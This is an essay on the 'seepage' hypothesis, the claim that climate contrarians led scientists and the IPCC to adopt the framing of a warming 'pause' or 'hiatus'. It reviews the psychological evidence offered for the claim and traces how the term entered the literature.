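# The seepage hypothesis: contrarian pressure and defensive framing in climate science and AI assessment

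## What the seepage hypothesis claims

Seepage occurs when scientists unintentionally adopt language or assumptions that came from outside science, or from a few dissenters, against the earlier norms of their field and without good scientific reason. In *Seepage* (2015), Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and three co-authors proposed that this had happened in climate science. Lewandowsky is a psychologist at the University of Bristol, Oreskes is a historian of science at Harvard, and James Risbey, one of the co-authors, works on climate at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They argued that years of attack from people who reject the science may have led climate scientists to take positions they would have been less likely to take without such loud opposition. Their main case was the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998. The idea could apply wherever findings bear on money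 and regulation, including in AI assessment.

### The temperature record and the IPCC

Scientists usually measure global warming by global mean surface temperature, which combines air temperature over land with the temperature of the sea surface. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Influence and seepage* that scientists first calculate how far each reading departs from its own station's long-term average, typically over 30 years. They then average these departures, or anomalies, across the globe, weighting each location by area.

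Since about 1970 the temperature anomalies have risen by roughly 0.17°C a decade. Greenhouse warming emerges over 30 years or more. Over 10 to 20 years the rate varies around this longer trend, partly because of changes in how much heat the oceans take up from the surface, in the sun's output and in the amount of volcanic haze in the upper atmosphere. Carbon dioxide can therefore rise every year while surface temperature does not. The rate over such short spans also depends heavily on the dates chosen. *The "Pause" in Global Warming* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2016) gives 0.31°C a decade for the 15 years centred on 1999 and 0.11°C for the 15 years centred on 2005. In the mid-1990s, before talk of a "pause" began, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had already cautioned policymakers to expect considerable natural variability from decade to decade.

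The IPCC summarizes climate research for governments. The United Nations agencies for meteorology and the environment set it up in 1988. It has 195 member countries, whose governments help review its reports and take part in its plenary sessions. It does no research of its own. Its authors assess the published literature and use a defined vocabulary to express how certain they are of each finding (IPCC, 2024). An IPCC report is the closest thing climate science has to an official statement, so a loaded word does more damage there than in a single journal article.

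### The contrarians and their use of uncertainty

Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, date the organised opposition to climate science in the United States to 1992, the year of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They describe a coalition of fossil fuel companies and their advocacy groups, conservative think tanks and foundations, and a few dissenting scientists. They cite one count in which 91 organisations in this network had a combined income of more than $7 billion between 2003 and 2010, though many of them also worked on other causes.

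The coalition wanted to prevent limits on emissions, and scientific uncertainty was one of its main tools. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's communications, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon set out in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and that coal and utility companies planned in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The 1998 *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, listed conditions for victory, one of which was that average citizens recognise uncertainties in climate science.

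This tactic is hard to answer because some of the uncertainty is real and honest scientists report it, but it does not follow that governments should wait. Lewandowsky and his co-authors argue that greater uncertainty is a reason to worry more about climate change, since a wider range of possible outcomes includes worse ones. Contrarians also used arguments other than doubt about the science. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, classified three decades of speeches in the US Congress and found that over a third of contrarian claims concerned the cost of climate policy, while attacks on the science were much rarer. Contrarian claims surged around major moments in climate policy: 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol; 2008–09, when Congress was considering a cap-and-trade bill; and 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement.

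People disagree about what to call these opponents. Scientists regard scepticism as part of their job, so "skeptic" flatters people whose doubts come from ideology. "Denier" has drawn criticism for its implied link to other kinds of denial. Boykoff (2016), in *Consensus and Contrarianism on Climate Change*, treats "contrarian" as the most accurate and least inflammatory of the three words. He and a colleague had earlier limited it to people with ideological motives for attacking climate science, which leaves out those whom the evidence has not yet convinced and those who merely dislike the proposed remedies. Here, a contrarian is simply someone who publicly rejects well-supported findings of a field. This does not include a climate scientist who measures a slower trend and publishes the result. No label is wholly neutral, though. The review *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* argues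 that words such as "skeptic" and "alarmist" help to turn the debate into a fight. Climate scientists have had to fear being called "alarmist".

### From a newspaper column to an IPCC report

In April 2006 the *Sunday Telegraph* ran a column by Bob Carter, a palaeoclimatologist at James Cook University in Australia, under the headline *There IS a problem with global warming… it stopped in 1998*. Carter cited official records from the University of East Anglia for what he called the "simple fact" that global average temperature did not increase between 1998 and 2005. Before the end of the month, Media Matters (2006), an American group that monitors the press, was documenting the claim's spread in US commentary.

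Carter anticipated the objection that the seven years from 1998 to 2005 were too short a period to judge climate. He wrote that a "global warming devotee" would call such a judgment silly and then treat the 28 years of warming from 1970 to 1998 as dangerous. The comparison fails because a greenhouse trend takes close to 28 years to become visible, so seven years is too short. Also, 1998 was exceptionally hot, so any trend starting there begins from a high point.

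Seven years later, the word "hiatus" appeared in the heading of a box in the IPCC's fifth assessment report. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* of 2013 put the warming trend for 1998–2012 at between a third and a half of the trend for 1951–2012. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record that lacked data for much of the Arctic, the trends were 0.04°C and 0.11°C per decade. The same box listed the 2000s as the warmest decade since measurements began. Carter had written that warming had stopped, whereas the IPCC was using "hiatus", which ordinarily means an interruption, to describe a slowdown.

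The seepage paper appeared in *Global Environmental Change* in May 2015. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes followed it with statistical work on the "pause" in late 2015 and 2016. In 2019, a somewhat larger group published a computer simulation of how contrarians might affect a scientific community.

### Two criteria and a condition

In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Seepage*, a summary of the paper with answers to likely questions, Lewandowsky describes seepage as vocal opponents making scientists more inclined to adopt certain positions than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe this effect directly because there is no climate science without opponents to use for comparison. The authors therefore offer two criteria for detecting it. Scientists must have adopted assumptions or language that originated outside the scientific community or among a small set of dissenters, and those assumptions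 must depart from the field's earlier norms and conventions.

The definition also requires that the conceptual rationale or the empirical support for a departure from convention be missing or weak. This excludes changes made for good reasons, such as when a field revises its practice after an outsider shows it a real anomaly.

Lewandowsky and his colleagues apply the hypothesis to the "pause", the idea that warming had stopped. They argue that this idea came from contrarians, in newspapers and on blogs, and that some climate scientists then wrote about the slowdown as a problem that needed solving, though they had long treated changes over a decade or so as fluctuations around a trend. In their view, the temperature record gave scientists no adequate reason to do so. Replying to a critic in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, Lewandowsky based the case on two points: scientists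 had given the slowdown undue attention compared with earlier spells of unusually fast warming, and this attention sometimes involved an unexplained and unjustified departure from long-standing practice.

The condition about scientific reasons matters most. A climate scientist could grant that contrarians were first to talk of a "pause" and still hold that the slowdown was puzzling enough to deserve study, in which case there was no seepage. The criteria also leave the cause open, because contrarian pressure would produce the pattern they describe, but other influences on research might produce it too. In the University of Bristol press release *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, Lewandowsky claimed only that contrarian pressure had contributed "at least to some degree" to scientists' re-examination of their theory, data and models. Four years later, Lewandowsky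 and colleagues called the evidence in the original paper circumstantial.

### Borrowed words and changed interpretations

The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, scientists only borrow contrarians' words, writing of a "pause" or "hiatus" when they know that the planet is still warming. In the strong form, the pressure changes how they interpret data. Lewandowsky's summary gives the example of a scientist who considers whether a short spell of slower warming challenges the fundamentals of greenhouse theory.

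Much of the evidence lies between the two. Several papers on the slowdown opened by contrasting the steady rise of greenhouse gases with a surface temperature that had hardly moved, as though theory required them to rise together. Risbey pointed out that climate scientists used to regard that expectation as a sign of ignorance, but "that which was not a conundrum now is". This change goes beyond vocabulary because it alters what readers think needs explaining. But when the critic, Richard Betts of the UK Met Office, asked for evidence that any climate scientist really thought the fundamentals were in doubt, Lewandowsky cited these opening sentences and acknowledged that the scientists who wrote them might not believe what the framing implied. His evidence concerns how scientists presented the slowdown, and it does not establish that anyone had come to interpret the data differently.

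A minority of researchers went further and took the slowdown as a sign that the climate may be less sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists had thought. The timing alone cannot show whether contrarian pressure contributed to this change of interpretation or whether it came only from the temperature data.

### Repeating a frame in order to refute it

According to the hypothesis, scientists can be subject to seepage even while they are arguing against contrarians. It attributes this to framing, the choice of words and comparisons that determines what needs to be explained. Suppose a journalist asks a climate scientist, "What about the 'pause' in warming?" The scientist replies that the oceans have been taking up more heat and that surface warming will pick up again. The reply may be correct in every detail, and it contradicts the claim that global warming is over, but the scientist has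 still accepted that there was a pause. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that the habits of good science make this concession more likely, since scientists feel obliged to explain things and answer intellectual challenges. The 2015 paper also identifies psychological pressures, including the wish not to look like an alarmist.

Among specialists the concession may do little harm, because they know what they mean by "pause". Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2015), in *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged "hiatus" in global warming*, argue that the public does not share this understanding and will take the word in its everyday sense, so they recommend "fluctuation" instead. In the 2016 article they also suggest that a paper could begin better, with no change to its physics, by recalling that the warming trend has long been known to include decadal ups and downs and then explaining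 what caused the latest one.

"Seepage: Climate change denial and its effect on the scientific community" advises scientists to answer contrarians' questions rather than ignore them, but without adopting the terms in which they are posed. It describes as a success the research that tested the claims that the sun or cosmic rays explain global warming and showed that they fail.

### What the authors do not claim

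Lewandowsky states flatly in his summary that research on the "pause" was not wrong. The research improved knowledge of how volcanic particles and ocean heat uptake affect warming over a decade, and none of it concluded that greenhouse warming had ceased. Lewandowsky and Risbey had themselves contributed to work on short-term variability. The authors accuse no one of bad faith. They call the adoption of contrarian framing unwitting, and they praise climate scientists for tirelessly rebutting false arguments under political pressure.

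Their denial of a "pause" is also narrower than it may sound. They accept that warming after 1998 was slower than the longer-term rate. In the late 2015 paper they test only whether warming had paused, not whether it had slowed significantly, though they say their other work suggests it had not. They also set aside whether warming had lagged behind climate model projections and what physical processes caused the fluctuation.

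Lewandowsky conceded that his dispute with Betts was mainly about semantics and scientists' motivations, but he still thought that it mattered "a great deal". He argued that governments find it hard to build or keep support for cutting emissions while the public believes that warming has paused. This is a claim about public opinion, and it could hold even if the research was sound, the motives were good, and no climate scientist ever changed their mind about the data.

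## Three psychological routes from public attack to scientific caution

Climate scientists deal with uncertainty every day, and many have spent years rebutting contrarians, so it is not obvious why contrarian arguments would influence them. Lewandowsky and his co-authors drew on three psychological effects to explain how this could happen: stereotype threat, pluralistic ignorance and the third-person effect. Psychologists had studied these mainly in students taking tests, students judging what their peers think, and media audiences, respectively. In his summary for Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky accepts that understanding these effects in other settings does not show that they operate in climate science.

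### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the pressure people feel to avoid confirming a bad stereotype of their group when something reminds them of it. For a climate scientist, the reminder could be a newspaper column or a hostile email that treats the whole field as alarmist. Lewandowsky predicts that scientists who worry about fitting this description will play down the danger. According to the 2015 paper, scientists may also "bend over backwards" to seem open to contrarian claims, for example by inviting contrarians to conferences or giving internet arguments more credence than they deserve. The climate blogger Sou (2015) reproduces this passage in *Seeps and SCAMS Part III*.

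Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson published the founding experiments in 1995. They gave students difficult verbal questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for admission to graduate school. They told some students the test would measure their verbal ability and others it would not. As *Chronic Stereotype Threat Is Associated With Mathematical Achievement* recounts, Black students solved fewer questions when they believed the test measured their ability. The samples were small, with about ten students per group in one experiment.

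This result differs from the behaviour Lewandowsky predicts. The Black students confirmed the stereotype against their wishes. A climate scientist who reacted the same way would sound more alarmist, but Lewandowsky expects the scientist to sound less alarmist. His prediction is plausible, since people can control their wording more easily than their score on a hard test, but the test experiments do not demonstrate it. The experiments also used a brief reminder just before a test, while the 2015 paper's abstract refers to "prolonged" stereotype threat.

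A broader version of the theory fits scientists better. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Mary Murphy argues that researchers have often confused the threat, which she sees as the worry itself, with one of its possible results. Someone who feels this worry may even do very well on an easy test because they are eager to disprove the stereotype. A scientist who picks the milder of two adjectives could also be trying to disprove a stereotype. But under this version, we can't predict what a person will do from the worry alone.

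Richard Betts, the Met Office scientist who criticised the seepage paper, did not think stereotype threat was an issue in his own community. In comments on Sou's blog, he wrote that its work was widely accepted and that he and his colleagues felt no pressure to play down the risks. He himself researched the higher-end risks. Lewandowsky's published reply dealt only with the "pause", not this objection. Sou asked why Betts had read the paper as if it were about the United Kingdom, when many of the scientists it cited were American or Australian.

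Betts concentrated on the UK because, he said, many of the papers on the "pause" came from scientists there, especially at the Met Office. Sou doubted that British authors were so prominent, and neither offered a count. If scientists under little attack took up the "pause" as readily as scientists under heavy attack, stereotype threat would be a poor explanation for it. But the theory allows for differences between countries, because the threat depends on the situation. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that he had faced attacks for his public statements and could not help thinking that they made him "water down" what he said. Betts and Dessler may both be right about themselves, but interviews with more scientists are a better guide than either man's account.

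Andy West, who rejects much of the mainstream view of climate danger, raised a different objection in *A key admission regarding climate memes*, a guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog. He granted that scientists would sometimes play down a threat to avoid seeming alarmist, but only "to a very modest degree". He thought alarmism carried little stigma in climate science and often brought some reward, such as publication. He gave no measurements, so the disagreement is between two observers' impressions.

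West's stronger point was that the mechanism can also work in reverse, since scientists who fear being called "deniers" might play down uncertainty to avoid looking anti-science. The theory of stereotype threat allows for both effects, so anyone who uses it to explain excessive caution also has to show that the fear of looking alarmist is the stronger fear. West also suggested that the scientific consensus itself might be a social product, but this does not follow, because pressure on how scientists word their findings does not change the temperature measurements.

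Researchers could test this route directly by reminding half of a group of climate scientists of the "alarmist" accusation and then asking the whole group to summarise the same findings. If the reminded scientists wrote no more cautiously than the others, that would be evidence against the route.

### Awareness as a remedy

Lewandowsky also proposes awareness as a remedy. He writes that knowing about the potential for seepage is "half the battle", and that there is evidence that knowing about stereotype threat is enough to limit its harm. He does not name a study in the summary, but the claim and the phrase both match *Knowing Is Half the Battle* (Johns, Schmader and Martens, 2005).

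Johns and his colleagues recruited 144 students from introductory statistics courses and analysed the results of the white participants, 75 women and 42 men. The students had 20 minutes for 30 GRE word problems. The researchers described the task to one group as a problem-solving exercise. They told a second group that it was a mathematics test for a study of gender differences. They told a third group the same thing, but added a short explanation of stereotype threat, which suggested to the women that any anxiety they felt could come from widely known stereotypes and have nothing to do with their ability.

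The table shows the share of attempted problems that each group solved, adjusted for the students' earlier scores on the SAT, the US college admission test.

| What the students heard | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving exercise | 58% | 53% |
| Mathematics test | 36% | 64% |
| Mathematics test, with stereotype threat explained | 53% | 56% |

Women did far worse than men when they thought they were taking a mathematics test, and the explanation removed almost all of the difference. Johns and colleagues proposed that it let women blame their nerves on the stereotype rather than on a lack of ability. Among women who heard the explanation, those who attributed more of their anxiety to stereotypes tended to score higher. But the effect already showed signs of fragility, weakening when the researchers included students who were not white and falling just short of statistical significance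 when they counted correct answers with a correction for guessing.

Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in eight laboratories with 1,502 participants, having fixed their methods and analysis in advance. Among the 822 women, the threat lowered scores by a negligible 0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. The original study, which compared 45 women, had found a loss of 0.82 standard deviations. Women in the replication scored lower than men on average, but the threat did not change the gap. This result casts doubt on the remedy as well as the effect, since an explanation can restore scores only if the threat has lowered them.

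*Do stereotypes have no effect on women's success in mathematics?*, an unsigned commentary in Russian, quotes a later version of the replicators' report, which covers nine laboratories and 1,709 participants. The replicators acknowledge that their tests may have been too easy to produce the effect, that many participants did not finish, and that all of the participants were American or Western European students. However, Toni Schmader, one of the original researchers, had supplied the materials and given detailed advice.

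Other large or careful studies have also found little or no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies, cited in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, found an average loss of 0.22 standard deviations for women in mathematics, about a quarter of what Johns and his colleagues reported. Flore and colleagues found no overall effect among Dutch schoolgirls (*The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*). *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reported the conclusion that the effects "range from negligible to small". The doubts extend to race, the subject of the original experiments. At a historically Black university, Alston, Darity and colleagues followed the design of earlier studies and found no effect on students' performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man.

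Murphy replies that a fair study needs high stakes, a very hard test and participants who care about the stereotype, and that many failed replications did not meet these conditions. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has faded as the stereotype has weakened, while the effect on Black students has persisted. A larger test of the effect on Black students is under way. For *PSA005*, the Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, planned to recruit 2,700 Black students at 27 US sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat. According to a comment under an essay by Inzlicht, a former stereotype threat researcher who now doubts the effect, the team was on its final analyses in December 2024.

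Commenters in the same discussion complained that defenders of the theory had moved from a claim about performance to a claim about feelings. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary prompted by *Registered Replication Report*, argues that the theory has to specify in advance when a stereotype should impair performance. The seepage hypothesis likewise has to specify how much hostility it takes to make scientists cautious and which scientists should respond, because otherwise almost any pattern of caution could be made to fit.

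Research on workplaces is closer to a working scientist's situation. The Russian commentary quotes a 2024 meta-analysis by Courtney von Hippel and colleagues. In it, employees who reported more stereotype threat also tended to report more exhaustion and less job satisfaction, and to perform worse (a correlation of –0.35 with job performance). These correlations do not show that the threat caused the worse performance, and none of the outcomes measures the accuracy or tone of professional judgments.

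Even if the 2005 result had held up, it would have been weak support for the advice to scientists. The explanation was meant to relieve anxiety that interfered with solving problems, whereas a scientist who softens a sentence to avoid an insult can still think clearly and has made a choice about wording. Awareness of the pressure might lead her to restore the sentence, or to overcorrect and write something too strong. It is still sensible for her to check that the evidence supports her wording, even if stereotype threat is not real.

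### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people hold a view but wrongly think they are in the minority. It can arise when a minority gets far more attention than its numbers warrant. Lewandowsky's example is a public debate full of claims that the IPCC has exaggerated the threat of climate change. Scientists who disagree with those claims may come to think that few others share their view, and so keep quiet in public, which makes the minority look even larger.

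In a classic demonstration, *Pluralistic ignorance and alcohol use on campus*, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, the students put themselves at about 5 and the average student at about 7. The two figures should have matched, because the average student's comfort is the average of all the students' own comfort. In a follow-up over one term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had misjudged, while the women's did not.

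The misjudgment also appears in a much larger study of attitudes to climate action. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, but that people estimated, on average, that only 43% of their fellow citizens were willing. The survey does not establish that contrarians cause this underestimate.

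*Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tests the cause more directly. The researchers showed 393 American adults a blog post that either endorsed or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten invented reader comments that either all endorsed or all rejected it. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers would support the post's basic argument. When the post endorsed the science, the average estimate was 65 if the comments agreed and 48 if they disagreed. Opposing comments had much the same effect on estimates of support for the post that rejected the science.

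This helps to answer one of West's objections, that contrarians had far too modest a voice to cause pluralistic ignorance, which he thought would take a constant and very effective presence in the world's media. Ten comments from strangers were enough to shift readers' estimates by about 17 points. But those readers were judging an anonymous audience about which they knew nothing else. A climate scientist knows what colleagues think from their papers, conferences and the IPCC's reports, so a few loud dissenters should mislead her much less. She might be more easily misled about opinions that colleagues rarely publish, such as whether they privately find the official reports too mild.

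Betts thought that pluralistic ignorance did not apply in the United Kingdom either, because most of the public and most politicians there accept the science. This alone is not a good reason, since pluralistic ignorance occurs only where a majority holds the view in question. British people do misjudge the agreement around them. King's College London's *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change* reports that the UK public guessed, on average, that 65% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. The actual figure was 99.9%. Redmond-King, in *Listen in*, argues that many MPs may not realise how much support climate action has.

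But Betts was talking about climate scientists, and these findings are about the public and politicians. He and his colleagues advised a government that accepted their work, and they had little reason to think themselves isolated. His objection is persuasive on that narrower point. A survey could test it by asking climate scientists for their own views and for their estimates of their colleagues' views. If the estimates were accurate, pluralistic ignorance could not explain the scientists' caution. If scientists underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, researchers would still have to show that those who underestimated it most were also the most reluctant to speak.

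### The third-person effect

The third-person effect is the tendency to think that persuasion works on others more than on oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), based on a few small, informal experiments. In one, he asked graduate students how much a campaign theme in an election for governor of New York had influenced voters, and how much it would have influenced the students themselves. About half thought it had more influence on New Yorkers in general, and very few thought the reverse. Later research has confirmed the gap, including a 2008 analysis in which Ye Sun, Zhongdang Pan and Lijiang Shen pooled 106 studies and found that people expected more influence on others than on themselves, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

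Lewandowsky also argues from this research that people are more affected by persuasive messages than they think, so scientists may be susceptible to contrarian arguments even when they know them to be false. For example, a climate scientist might read contrarian blogs to rebut them and take no precautions because she assumes that only lay readers are at risk. After seeing the term "the pause" many times, she might come to think of it as the ordinary name and use it in a paper.

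When people think a message influences others more than themselves, the gap between the two estimates does not show which one is wrong. They may underestimate its influence on themselves, as Lewandowsky supposes, or they may judge that correctly and overestimate its influence on others. To support his conclusion, a study also has to measure the actual influence.

*Science by social media* tested part of the third-person effect. Participants rated the statement that other people's comments left their opinion of a blog post completely unaffected, and their average answer was almost exactly neutral. But support for the post that endorsed mainstream science was 3.44 on a five-point scale when the comments agreed with it and 3.05 when they did not, so comments can sway people who are unsure whether they do. The experiment did not ask how much comments would sway other people, so it did not test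 the full effect. Among those who read the mainstream post, hostile comments barely changed beliefs about climate change itself, which averaged 3.41 with friendly comments and 3.40 with hostile ones. Those readers were lay people, and a climate scientist's beliefs about the physics should be even harder to change, though her choice of words may be easier to influence.

Betts accepted that the third-person effect might occur but saw no reason why it should favour contrarians, since he thought it applied just as much, "if not more", to ideas from the mainstream side. West argued similarly that the effect needs messages with wide reach and constant repetition, and that mainstream climate messages had more of both. Lewandowsky did not answer this objection either. It is a good objection because the effect has no political direction. For it to produce seepage, scientists would have to absorb more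 from the contrarian claims they dismiss than from the mainstream ideas they hear from colleagues every day, and nothing in the research on media audiences suggests that they would.

The third-person effect is also the hardest of the three to test by asking scientists. If a scientist says contrarians have not influenced her, a believer in seepage can treat her denial as evidence of the effect, in which case no answer could count against the hypothesis. A fairer test would compare what scientists write. Those who spend much of their time rebutting contrarians should have adopted words like "pause" sooner and used them more often than colleagues in the same field who ignore contrarians. If they did not, the third-person effect would have little to do with how the word entered the literature.

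## How the warming "pause" entered the climate literature

Psychological evidence can show at most that climate scientists might absorb contrarian ideas. To argue that they did, Lewandowsky and his co-authors examine where the claim of a "pause" in warming began, how it reached the journals and the IPCC, and how scientists had treated earlier swings in temperature.

### From "stopped" to "pause"

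In 2006 Bob Carter claimed in a column that global warming had "stopped", and in 2007 David Whitehouse asked in the *New Statesman*, a British magazine, whether it had. According to Nerlich's *The pause* (2015), neither used the word "pause". Nerlich searched databases of news and scientific articles for the word and found its first relevant newspaper use in Singapore's *Straits Times* in September 2009. A month later Richard Kerr, a reporter for the journal *Science*, wrote that bloggers were "having a field day" with a decade of apparent stagnation and that climate researchers were beginning to answer them in the peer-reviewed literature. He summed up their answer: "The pause in warming is real enough, but it's just temporary."

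Kerr described nearly what the seepage hypothesis predicts, more than five years before it was published. Researchers had taken up a question that bloggers were asking, and rejected the bloggers' conclusion while accepting that there was a pause. But the word "pause" may have come from Kerr or the researchers rather than the bloggers. Nerlich did not search blogs, so bloggers could have used it earlier. A reader of Nerlich's post quoted a Met Office press release from September 2009 that used the other common word, "hiatus". Met Office scientists had found that climate models quite often produced a single decade without warming even as greenhouse gases rose, and they called such a decade a hiatus.

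Contrarians therefore supplied the claim that warming had stopped, while scientists and science reporters may have chosen the milder words for it. Critics of the seepage hypothesis later objected that its proponents had never traced the term's origin. But the first criterion for seepage covers borrowed assumptions as well as borrowed language, and the assumption that a flat decade needs a special explanation could have come from contrarians even if the word "hiatus" did not.

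The claim reached a mass audience in 2012. In January the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, ran an article by David Rose that quoted Benny Peiser, director of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy, as saying that the world was "well into the second decade of the pause". In October Rose wrote that warming had stopped 16 years earlier. On its blog, the Met Office pointed out errors in both articles. Although it had disputed the claim, the Met Office used the word "pause" in a title the following July, when it briefed journalists with three papers on "the recent pause in global warming".

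Nerlich's counts show how abruptly interest grew.

| Year | News items containing "pause in global warming" | Journal articles containing "pause" and "global warming" |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | 2 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 |
| 2012 | 23 | 2 |
| 2013 | 138 | 5 |
| 2014 | 147 | 9 |
| 2015 (to late September) | 102 | 8 |

Her two searches used different phrases, and the second missed most of the papers on the subject, so the columns are useful only for their timing. News coverage rose sharply in 2012 and 2013, and the journals followed from 2013. That order is consistent with scientists responding to the press, but also with a simpler explanation in which journalists and scientists both reacted to a lengthening run of years with slow warming, and scientists took longer to publish.

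*Media Discourse on the Climate Slowdown* (Boykoff, 2014) also shows the jump in 2013. Boykoff searched the headlines and opening paragraphs of 50 news sources in 20 countries, from 2004 to 2013, for "global warming" together with "pause" or "hiatus". Most of the coverage dismissed the more extreme claims, but Boykoff thought it still gave contrarians publicity.

The British public seems to have barely noticed the "pause". Pidcock (2014), in *How scientists, media and the public see the surface warming 'pause'*, describes a poll by the climate website Carbon Brief, which showed people a list of real and invented news stories. Only one in 20 recalled hearing that climate change had stopped over the past 16 years. In the United States, the share of people who thought climate change was not happening rose by seven percentage points after April 2013, and the researchers who reported the rise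 attributed it largely to coverage of the "pause". In Britain, at least, scientists who felt they had to explain the slowdown were probably answering journalists and bloggers more than the public.

### What the journals meant by it

Two Nature journals published special issues on the subject in early 2014. In *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018) counted 224 peer-reviewed articles published by the end of 2016 that referred to a "pause" or "hiatus" in the title or abstract. Only 90 gave a start date, an end date and the temperature record they used, the minimum needed to check the claim.

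Those 90 papers defined the pause in different ways. Their start years ranged from 1995 to 2004, and the periods lasted from about 10 to 20 years, with a median of 15. Few of the papers gave a statistical reason for their start year. *Hiatus or Bye-atus?* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2015) reports just as much variation in an earlier set of 40 papers. The supposed onset in those papers fell between 1993 and 2003, and the average length of the pause was 13.5 years.

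Scientists often disagree about when a gradual change began, but the disagreement matters here because moving the start date by a few years can nearly triple a trend this short or cut it by two thirds. Two papers on "the pause" might therefore have been explaining quite different trends.

The figure of 224 measures how popular the subject became better than it measures how many scientists accepted the contrarian frame, because it includes papers that disputed the "pause" in their abstracts. In one of the special issues, Sonia Seneviratne and colleagues called the term "ill-chosen and even misleading" and showed that extreme heat over land had kept increasing. Lewandowsky and colleagues regard such papers as exceptions. They judged that most of the 40 or so articles they knew of in 2015 treated the pause as meaningful and in need of explanation, though they did not publish a tally.

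The meaning of the word also changed. Most early papers used "pause" in its everyday sense, for a period with no warming trend, while later ones often used it for a period of slower warming. Risbey and colleagues think this shows that researchers were unclear about what they were studying. The change could also be called progress, because the later claim is much closer to the temperature record, which shows at least some warming in nearly all of the periods that scientists had labelled a pause. But if scientists were retreating to a claim they could defend, they kept the old name for it, and readers who knew the name from headlines had no way of telling that it now meant something else. Whether even the weaker claim passes a statistical test is a separate question.

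Lewandowsky and colleagues also collected eight sentences, mostly from the opening paragraphs of journal articles, to show how scientists presented the slowdown. Matthew England and colleagues (2014) contrasted rising greenhouse gases with a surface temperature that had "remained more or less steady since 2001". Robert Kaufmann and colleagues (2011) found it "unclear why global surface temperatures did not rise between 1998 and 2008". Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie (2013) went furthest, describing the lack of warming as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic [human-caused] forcing causes climate warming".

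Kosaka and Xie then answered the challenge they had posed by tracing the slowdown to surface cooling in the tropical Pacific. England and colleagues expected rapid warming to resume. Opening a paper with such a challenge may be little more than a way to interest an editor.

Some of the eight quotations are weaker evidence than others. Benjamin Santer and colleagues (2014) wrote only that temperatures had "shown slower warming since 1998 than previously", which was true in the records they had. Elsewhere in their article, Lewandowsky and colleagues credit Santer with putting "pause" in quotation marks. They chose the eight sentences and did not report how many papers opened in this way, so the quotations show that the framing appeared in prominent journals but not that it was typical.

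### "Hiatus" in the IPCC's 2013 report

The "pause" was already in the news when the IPCC was finishing its fifth assessment report. The June 2013 draft of the report's summary for policymakers mentioned the slower warming of 1998–2012. Governments' objections to the draft are in the IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers*.

Germany marked its objection as high priority. It argued that periods of 10 to 15 years could mislead readers about climate change and asked why the authors had chosen 1998. It also wanted "hiatus" removed from the entire report, because dictionaries define the word as a pause or interruption and warming had only slowed. Germany reminded the authors that their predecessors had refused in 2007 to show a 15-year trend in one of their figures, because short-term variability dominates periods of that length.

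That reminder is some of the best evidence for the second criterion for seepage, a departure from the field's earlier conventions. In 2007 the IPCC considered a 15-year trend unsuitable for a figure, but in 2013 it called one a "hiatus" and discussed it in a separate box in its report.

Other governments made different requests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Global warming slowing* (2013) reported from leaked documents that Belgium objected to starting any statistic in 1998, and that the United States asked for the leading hypothesis to be included, which was that more heat was going into the deep ocean. Hungary, which fully accepted that humans were causing climate change, wanted the summary to leave "climate sceptics" fewer points to attack. The Netherlands asked for a separate box on topics "subject to intense controversy, such as the hiatus". Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists,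 an American advocacy group, warned that if the IPCC left the subject out, "denialists" would seize on the omission.

Government delegates and the report's authors met in Stockholm in September to agree on the final wording. A Japanese-language summary by GISPRI (2013), a research institute in Tokyo, describes a long debate over the slowdown. Many participants feared that sceptics would pull out sentences "cynically". They looked for a way to make it as clear as possible that the 15-year "hiatus" rested on a single variable, was too short to be significant for the climate system, and depended on the choice of start year. Saudi Arabia pressed throughout the meeting for more emphasis on uncertainty.

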